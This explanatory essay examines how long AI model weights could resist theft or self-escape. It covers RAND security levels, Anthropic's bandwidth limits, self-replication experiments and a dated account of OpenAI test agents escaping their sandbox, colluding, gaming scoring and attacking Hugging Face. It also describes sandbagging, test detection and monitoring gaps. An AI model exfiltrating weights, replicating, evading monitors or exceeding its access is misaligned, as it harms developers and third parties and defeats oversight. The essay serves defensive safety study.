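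## Can anything measurable slow the loss of a model's weights?

Nuclear breakout estimates were possible because enrichment is slow and inspectors could count the centrifuges. Copying a model's weights is usually quick, and outsiders can't watch it happen, but a developer can slow it down by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. This limit is the closest thing AI has to a centrifuge count, although so far only the developers know the numbers. Most published work on protecting weights grades a company's defences by the kind of attacker they should stop, not by rates or times.

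### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for grading security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes by their money, staff, skills and existing access, and defines the level of security a developer would need against each class. *Security*, a talk from May 2025, described Level 1 as protection against amateurs, Level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and Level 5 as protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. Levels 2 and 4 fall in between.

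To decide what each level should require, RAND's researchers listed 38 routes someone might use to get at a model's weights. Some are purely digital, while others involve bribing staff or entering a building. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and used their opinions to score each route from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. A defence against a route generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that route. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so only Levels 4 and 5 need defences against them.

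Each score is a rough estimate of the probability that a single operation by that class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protections. The scores don't measure how long the operation would take, so two attackers could have the same score even if one needed a weekend and the other a year. The experts also disagreed most about the strongest attackers, whose speed a government would most want to know.

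Level 5 comes closest to including a time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack Level 5 should withstand as comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If a company met Level 5, its weights should survive an attempt lasting years. But the years describe the attacker's effort, and they don't come from measuring how long a defence lasted. A company that falls short of Level 5 can't tell from this how long it would hold out.

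Physical security does have such times. The same draft standard borrows US government rules for secure rooms, which require a response to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Presumably the extra ten minutes reflect how much a locked container delays a thief. The draft leaves each company to decide how much delay is enough for the digital defences around the weights.

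### Where companies stand

Companies have been reluctant to say which RAND level they meet. The speaker in *Security* could only give a personal estimate because the information was not public. Anthropic has published more than most, but it uses its own scale. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers this standard should stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated" insiders. The standard resembles RAND's Level 3, but its commitment on insiders is weaker.

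Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). A revision that day extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover the employees best placed to take the weights.

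People also disagree about whether Anthropic met the standard it kept. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic was probably not protected against corporate spies at those companies. Anthropic's deputy security chief responded with a note, which the critic was unsure how to interpret. Whoever is right about the commitment, the argument about hosting complicates estimates of escape time. If a model is stored in several places, its escape time depends on the least secure of them, which the developer may not run.

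Little had changed by August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the company's report, says that sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods were still out of scope. Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet protect its weights against them. It also expected the problem to get harder, partly because stealing weights becomes more attractive as companies close off other ways of copying a model's abilities.

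Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic now names RAND's Level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments only make sense if competitors match them, since a company that kept them alone might fall behind. That may well be true, but it means Anthropic does not promise to meet Level 4 by itself.

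Work on Level 5 has so far produced designs. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the draft by Thiergart and colleagues a year later. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. Weights would be kept in "enclaves", groups of computers with no connection to outside networks, where only approved code could run. The Task Force is not sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

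RAND was more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already build these to Level 5 with proven technology. They would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people would be allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but they would not suit a laboratory that changes its models every week.

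The firmest time estimates in this work are therefore for the defender, who needs several years to build defenses and then six months to activate them. These estimates help a company decide how early it must start, which was one of the terms in the earlier calculation of a buffer below a capability threshold. They don't indicate how long an attacker would need to steal the weights in the meantime.

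### Slowing the copy

A defender's main natural advantage is that weights are big. RAND assumed that leading models take up terabytes of storage and would keep growing, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. The model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Most people who use a model need only its answers, which are tiny compared with its weights. A developer can therefore limit outgoing data so that the answers get through but removing a whole model is very slow.

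Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, calling them "egress bandwidth controls". They restrict the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold the weights. An attempt to remove a model should show up as unusually heavy traffic, which the company's systems can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. It reported that setting the limits had also helped by forcing it to find out where its data was going. In its fuller report, Anthropic called the control experimental and said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

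Anthropic wants copying the weights to take longer than noticing the copying, which is the same as the timing condition. The shortest time in which the weights could leave by a limited route is the file size divided by the highest rate the limit allows, and a developer knows both numbers. This calculation also resembles Heinonen's division for centrifuges.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects an attempt to remove the weights. Each company would set its own limit, low enough to make removal infeasible "within acceptable time scales", though their draft doesn't define what is acceptable. They assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they say a company would need other controls if that assumption failed. If much smaller models became equally capable, the same limit would delay removal for less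 time.

A low limit also makes the developer's own work harder. Under the draft, a company would usually have to carry a model between enclaves on encrypted physical media, and training one model across several sites might become impractical. A company in a hurry would be tempted to raise the limit. If the limit is set in software, the developer can raise it severalfold by changing a setting, whereas Iran could not speed up its old centrifuges that way. This seems a good reason to prefer a limit set in hardware.

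The larger weakness is that a limit covers only the exit it is on. Someone could take the weights from a second, less secure copy, or carry them out on a disk, without passing through that exit. This is the AI version of sneak-out, and even a precise figure for the guarded exit doesn't account for it. Developers need other controls to close these routes. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

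Outsiders also can't check the figure. The IAEA published Iran's uranium stock, but developers don't publish their limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's August 2026 report included such limits among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Withholding details of its weaknesses is reasonable, since they would help a thief, but a government that wanted to use the figure would have to trust the company or send someone to check.

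Finally, a limit on data does not protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that knowledge of how to build better models isn't contained in a single file, and that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such a leak could shorten a rival's development time considerably, but it would not help the model itself escape.

### What has leaked so far

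There are very few public cases to test an estimate against. RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, of a leading model leaking with no way to get it back. The definite case is LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, whose weights appeared online in March 2023. The arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, so that leak shows how hard it is to recall a file that many people hold, but not how long a closely guarded file would stay secure.

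In a more recent incident, in April 2026, contractors at outside firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to its models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could query the model but could not copy its weights. According to ai.rud.is, Mythos Preview was reachable for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The incident is still a warning about the timing condition, because almost all of the lost time came before Anthropic knew.

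The short public record is not very reassuring. RAND warns that the public learns of only some attacks and that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. Several of its experts said that nearly all the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### A thief outside and a model inside

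*Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that RAND wrote its security levels with human attackers in mind, and lists a model's own escape as a separate danger. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider. They expect defences against such a model to overlap substantially with those against states, but their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for it.

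A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model starts the transfer. Disconnecting the weights from outside networks also helps against both, as does allowing only approved code to run beside them. The draft would also keep experiments run by models working as researchers outside the enclaves, so that these models could not directly reach the weights. Requiring a physical key and a second person's approval should help too, since a model would have to deceive or recruit at least one person. But background interviews, interlocking doors and the threat of prison are no use against a model.

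The main difference between an outside thief and a model taking its own weights is where each starts. Anthropic divides an attack into getting in, gaining wider permissions, and then finding and removing the weights. A model that the company uses for its own research is already past the first stage, and its normal work may require some of the permissions a thief would need to gain in the second. Such models already work close to sensitive systems, as in one incident from the August 2026 report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and neither that agent nor the others it launched were monitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. Anthropic did not describe this as an attempt to take the weights, but an outside thief would have had to work hard to get the same access.

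The ASL-3 standard also has a gap, because it does not require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines an insider as "sophisticated" by their access to the systems that process weights, regardless of skill. A research agent with the same access would presumably count as one. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 without having shown much about how long its own model would need to escape.

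A state may spend years preparing to steal a model's weights before it takes any step inside the company. RAND says that states build tools in advance and reuse them, so one more theft costs them far less than the total would suggest. Starting the clock at the first unauthorised step leaves out all of that preparation and makes the theft look faster than it was. A model already inside the company needs less preparation, so the same clock would cover more of its attempt, though there might be little to time.

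Once the weights are out, a thief probably has the advantage. RAND says that someone who has stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and a state already has that computing power. A model that got out alone would have to find computers and set itself up on them. Researchers have begun to test whether models can do this. So a model may get out sooner than a thief could but take longer to get running, and an estimate for one could be badly wrong for the other. Because a thief and a model can help each other, a cautious planner should probably use the shorter time for each stage.

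### When the weights are already public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights and other people download them, the developer no longer controls them, so there is no breakout time to estimate. RAND left published models out of its study for much the same reason, since protecting particular copies of a public file achieves nothing. It thought a developer should decide whether to publish by asking if the model's risks justify controlling access. The developer has to decide this before publishing, because it can't take the model back if it later finds a dangerous ability.

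Published models also affect how long it is worth guarding the others. According to the September 2026 proposal for limits based on breakout time, the best published models were six to eight months behind the leaders. One writer, at ai.rud.is, thinks the gap has already closed in at least one case, with the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If the gap is about six months, someone who steals a leading model has an advantage for about that long before anyone can download a similar one. This is much less reassuring when a misaligned model escapes, because the danger then comes partly from that particular model's goals.

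## How close are AI systems to replicating on their own?

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems can replicate without human help, and at first the systems mostly could not. By spring 2026, several models could break into a poorly protected computer, copy a complete model onto it and start the copy, often in under an hour. The tests have shown much less about whether such copies would last once people tried to remove them.

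### The first tests and RepliBench

ARC Evals, a testing team that later became METR, examined GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and found it ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Later that year the team built four simple agents from language models and gave them twelve tasks relevant to autonomous replication, of which the agents completed only the easiest.

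The UK government's AI Security Institute published a much larger set of tests in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided replication into four abilities and wrote 20 families of tasks to measure them:

- **Obtaining resources.** The agent has to get money or computers, for example by opening an account with a cloud provider or passing an identity check.
- **Obtaining weights.** It has to copy a model's weights to another server, past security measures of varying strength.
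- **Replicating onto computers.** It has to set up a working copy on a new machine. In the hardest version, the copy must then be able to do the same.
- **Persisting.** It has to keep its access to the new machines and stay out of human control for long periods.

The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest variants. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

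score = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model can therefore score 50 percent while succeeding in fewer than 7 percent of its attempts. This scoring method is reasonable for an early warning, because an escaped model might be able to try many times, but it is too generous for any step where the first failure would set off an alarm.

The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine or sending cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity check every time, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on weights or to set up copies that would keep running. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do each of them separately might still fail to do them in sequence.

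By the summer of 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on a subset of 11 of the 20 families, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. The newer models were still best at getting money and computers and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running. A real attempt would need every stage to work, and a model with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13 percent of the time.

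The Institute concluded that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. Later tests suggest that models have since improved a great deal on at least one of the weaknesses it identified.

### Copying onto a machine the model can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to report successful replication, though they used an easier test. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, both with published weights. According to *AI can now replicate itself*, a news account of the study, one model made a separate, working copy of itself in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten.

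In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the Fudan group then reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could replicate. Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on similar tasks and judged the risk minimal. The Fudan researchers said they had followed the same protocol as the two companies.

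Part of the disagreement is over what counts as replication. The Fudan agents had direct access to the place where the copy would go, so they did not have to break in, earn money or pass an identity check. Their results are good evidence about the ability to set up a copy, but provide little evidence about the other three abilities RepliBench tests.

Xudong Pan, one of the Fudan researchers, has since run experiments in which models needed only a little prompting to break into remote systems and copy themselves there to gain resources, according to Will Knight's August 2026 newsletter for WIRED, reposted by Fast Feed. Pan told Knight that the experiments don't prove uncontrolled spread will happen tomorrow, but are a good reason to evaluate the risk before people deploy more autonomous agents.

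### Breaking in first

In a May 2026 test described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research gave each agent a single instruction to break into a named server and install a full working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a test question. The servers contained planted flaws that were easy to exploit.

The table shows results for the first target. "All runs" includes those in which the model refused the task.

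| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
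| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

News reports mostly used the 81 percent and 33 percent figures, which leave out refusals. This is the right way to measure ability, since a model that refuses once may agree when the request is worded differently. Palisade found that Alibaba's Qwen models often refused but could be persuaded if the task was presented as a hacking contest or a safety test. The samples are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. With 36 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is roughly 65 to 90 percent, though the rise from 6 percent within a year is far too big to be chance.

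Nearly all of that rise came from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 got full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights across in only eight, and only two of the copies worked. Opus 4.6 got in and copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs. So although the AI Security Institute had found setting up a copy to be a weak point in the summer of 2025, it was much less of one by February 2026. The test could not show whether the models had also become better at breaking in, because the break-in was so easy that Opus 4 already succeeded every time.

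Only the Qwen models in the study copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install a copy of Qwen instead. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Claude could install another developer's model on a vulnerable machine.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. It started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine and gave it one prompt. The model broke into a second machine and started a copy there, which did the same to a third, and the third to a fourth. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which Palisade stopped the experiment. Palisade says one copy usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The larger Qwen model, which Palisade tested more extensively, usually failed. Its success rate fell from 19 percent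 at the first step to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third, though the later targets had different flaws and may have been harder to break into.

### What security specialists objected to

Most of the objections concerned the targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade concedes much of this. Its targets lacked the usual layers of defence, and each stored a login for the whole machine where the agent could find it, which real websites rarely do.

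In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, argued much as RAND did that hundreds of gigabytes moving around a monitored network should attract attention. A traditional computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) is tiny by comparison. Watkins thought replication was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos because it would need too many resources, and worried more about criminals using AI agents to speed up attacks they already carry out. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached" but considered the speed of improvement new.

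These objections give good reason to doubt that a leading model could have spread across the internet in May 2026, but less reason to doubt the trend. Size makes the largest models harder to spread, but Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 and needs only one data-centre chip. The defences missing from Palisade's targets matter only while models can't get past them, and an experiment with easy targets can't show how long that will be. OpenAI's agents did get into a real company's systems two months later.

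### Smaller models and cheaper machines

Two later studies looked at replicators that would not need a leading model. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto and elsewhere released a worm driven by an AI model into an isolated virtual network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The model could run on a single chip. Ordinary worms usually rely on one flaw, which defenders can fix, but this one looked for whatever flaw each machine had. Fortune (2026) reports that it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week without human involvement.

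The worm's individual attempts often failed, but it spread anyway because many copies could keep attacking a difficult machine until one attack worked. Most of the other studies report success rates per attempt, which can therefore understate what a group of copies could do. These rates can also overstate it if a failed attempt alerts someone who then removes the whole group.

In October, Anthropic published a study of still cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model,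 and anything stronger could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests.

Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. They expected these replicators to be slow, taking days to double in number, but hard to shut down because they would have no central point. The projection assumes that the trend continues and that the tests did not leave out the hard steps. The second assumption seems more doubtful.

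A small public model that spread this way would be a serious nuisance and perhaps much worse, but it would not have escaped, because its weights were already public. Almost all the replication tests so far also start with weights the agent already has, so they measure what might happen after an escape.

### Why an hour per copy is not an escape time

Palisade's agents started with a model file ready to copy on a machine they were free to use. Their time of 30 to 60 minutes therefore doesn't include getting a guarded file out of the developer's systems, which Jan Leike expected to be the hardest part, so it shouldn't be read as the escape time of a current AI system.

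The time per copy also covers only successful attempts. If an attempt takes 45 minutes and one in three succeeds, a copy will take an average of 2 hours and 15 minutes, assuming failures take as long as successes and go unnoticed. Against a well-defended target, the success rate could be close to zero, and then the time for a successful attempt would hardly matter.

Palisade's agents did not have to search for a target either, because the prompt named it. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding internet-facing servers that have suitable chips and are easy to break into. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have such chips. According to The Decoder, Palisade's public simulator combines the measured times and success rates with an unlimited supply of targets, and on those assumptions Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is one doubling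 about every 53 minutes. Growth at this rate would stop when the easy targets ran out, and nobody knows how many there are.

Bigger models would take longer to copy and need more hardware to run. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes and need two high-end chips. RAND assumed that leading models take up terabytes. A two-terabyte model would take about 17 times as long to send over the same connection and would need a group of chips at its destination, which narrows the choice of targets much further. An escaping model might get round this by installing a smaller model in its place, as Claude did in Palisade's test, but the model that spread would then be less capable and would not be the one that escaped.

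A copying time measured in a laboratory is probably best used as a minimum for the last stage of an escape. A developer could reasonably make the cautious assumption that a working copy may be running within an hour of the model's weights reaching an outside machine with enough chips. This estimate doesn't include the time needed for the earlier stages.

### What a lasting population would need

Copies that spread quickly may still die out if people remove them quickly. Whether the number grows depends on how many new copies each one makes in its lifetime:

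new copies per copy = copies made per day × days before removal

The population of AI copies grows if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before defenders remove it, and shrinks if each makes fewer than one. Suppose each copy makes another every two days. If defenders remove copies after one day on average, each makes an average of half a copy and the population dies out. If removal takes four days, each makes two and the population keeps doubling. A slow replicator on household devices could therefore outlast a fast one in data centres if nobody checks those devices for copies.

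The tests provide little evidence about the second term. In Palisade's experiment, nobody was trying to remove the copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario with some pressure, in which an automated process regularly shuts down parts of the service an agent is running. That is closer to real conditions, but a scheduled process is a much weaker threat than a security team that has noticed an intruder and is looking for its other copies.

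*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024, preserved by Longterm Wiki) considers a longer-term scenario in which AI agents that no human controls acquire computers and multiply. Their weights would first have to leave developers' control through theft, escape or publication. The agents would then need an income, a supply of chips and a way to avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale.

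Agents need income to pay for chips unless they steal the use of them. Palisade estimates that renting the single chip its smaller Qwen models need costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for each copy running continuously. A thousand copies would have to earn about a million dollars a month to pay for their hardware. Criminal groups do earn sums like that, but RepliBench's evidence that models could earn money came from tests in which they persuaded simulated people. In 2025 the models also failed the identity checks meant to keep out customers like them, though the AI Security Institute expected scores on those checks to improve substantially as models got better at generating images.

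METR was more pessimistic about shutdown. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises its view that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down agents running on hidden clusters of computers. This was an argument about what highly capable agents could do, and METR had no such agents to test. METR gave priority to measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt, rather than proposing a special threshold for replication, and the large developers have since moved replication off their own lists of thresholds. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that could run a business, hide from the police and repair its own servers would show its ability on many other tests first. But it means that fewer people are measuring the specific skills an agent would need to survive.

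### Would they try, and do they know it is a test?

Most of these studies told the model to replicate, but a few tested whether models do so without a direct instruction. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave models a cluster of computers to manage and put them under operational pressure, such as heavy demand. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves. In another experiment that Palisade cites, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model then had an opportunity to copy out its weights, it took it in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

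Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in the WIRED newsletter, notes that researchers often have to put models in contrived situations to produce this behaviour. A model that adds copies of itself to handle more traffic may only be doing a routine engineering task. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests by December 2025. That is reassuring about the models of the time, provided they behaved in the tests as they would have elsewhere.

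That condition has become harder to meet. In the original RepliBench runs, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on. Others reported finishing tasks they had not started, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December 2026 that one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

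The 96 percent is difficult to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it suspects one nearly all the time there too, it can't use that suspicion to distinguish tests from real work, and might behave much the same in both. If the rate in ordinary use is only 5 percent, the model could behave well in tests and badly at work. The figure also comes from tests of how a model chooses to behave, which are the easiest to distort in this way because a model can look safe just by declining.

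Tests of ability have a different weakness, which is that a model can sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. The AI Security Institute found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models reasoning openly about underperforming and found none, although in a few cases a model recognized that it was being evaluated and acted differently. The Institute acknowledges that models might have sandbagged in ways its monitor could not detect. Its detection methods were also less accurate on a larger model and a more complicated task, partly because honest and deliberate mistakes look similar on hard tasks.

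Successes in these tests should carry more weight than failures when estimating an escape time. A model can't fake a working copy on another machine, so each success shows that it could do at least that much under those conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacked the ability, or that it refused, gave up early or held back. Palisade's larger Qwen model refused in 62 percent of runs at the first target, none at the second and 78 percent at the third. A tester who counted those refusals as inability would have thought the model's skills varied widely from one server to the next.

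## Would an escape be noticed in time?

Nobody was trying to stop the agents in the laboratory tests of replication. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and staff at both companies had to work out what was happening and stop it. The dated accounts they have since published are some of the best public evidence on how long detection and response take. The attack was not an escape, because the models behind the agents apparently ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and none of the accounts mentions weights leaving the company.

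### Three months of activity at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

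By then, agents had spent more than two months misusing an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software packages. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. All times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first unexpected file to the internal service | |
| 12 May | Left a first message there for other agents | |
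| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | |
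| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Took their last action at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI research computers | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |
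| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the experimental model's whole family and locked away the weights |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' transcripts for METR. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that opened on 8 July, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved, and they were looking for clues about how the test was scored so they could cheat.

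The attack was fading before anyone stopped it. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. The runs can't have ended in response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved. The attack might have lasted much longer if the runs had continued, so its short duration is weak evidence that the defences worked.

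### A week, several weeks or two months

Reports of the incident give different durations, mostly because they start from different events. Hugging Face published its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline's summary, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The METR investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it describes about a week.

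Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts from the alert on 27 June and the sighting a month before it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main part of the attack to July and the activity leading up to it to May. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) also goes back to May, starting with a training run on the 7th. By that timeline, the whole episode lasted more than two months.

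The choice of starting point makes an enormous difference to how quick OpenAI's response looks:

| Counting from | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
|---|---|
| First unexpected file, 20 April | 90 days |
| First message to other agents, 12 May | 68 days |
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | 54 days |
| Alert after which the test continued, 27 June | About 22 days |
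| Return to the internet, 8 July | Nearly 12 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8½ days |
| Alert that led to the shutdown, 19 July | 5½ hours |

Escape time is measured from the first unauthorised step, which would favour one of the dates in May. But it is also measured for a particular system, and the agents in July were different from those in May. According to Willison, OpenAI did not begin training the model that did most of the damage until 11 June. On a strict reading, that model's escape time would be measured separately and start no earlier than June.

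But that reading is too generous to OpenAI, because the later agents benefited from what earlier ones had done. The experimental model trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access were still available. When staff rebuilt the service, agents running that model soon found a new way to exchange messages. A developer that started timing again with every new model would miss this kind of progress.

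### Seeing it and stopping it

The late-May sighting of message-board activity and forbidden internet access did not count as detection for the timing condition, because news of it did not reach the people in charge of incidents. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

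The alert of 27 June came within about a day of the agents taking control of the internal service. It reached responders, who correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. The problem in this case was that decision rather than slow detection, so a faster alarm would not have helped.

On 5 July, staff finally treated the activity as a security incident. They took the service offline, removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were back on the internet. The fix for the known problem had held for about a day after testing resumed. This may be the incident's most useful figure for planning, because it suggests that a response isn't finished while the model that caused the trouble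 is still running and able to look for another way out.

Hugging Face did better, cutting the agents off on Monday, about two and a half days after they first obtained internal data at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian IT firm, reports that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. About 44 percent of the agents' recorded actions took place on Saturday. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

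Identifying whose AI was responsible took longest. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose model it was. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not share what they knew until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

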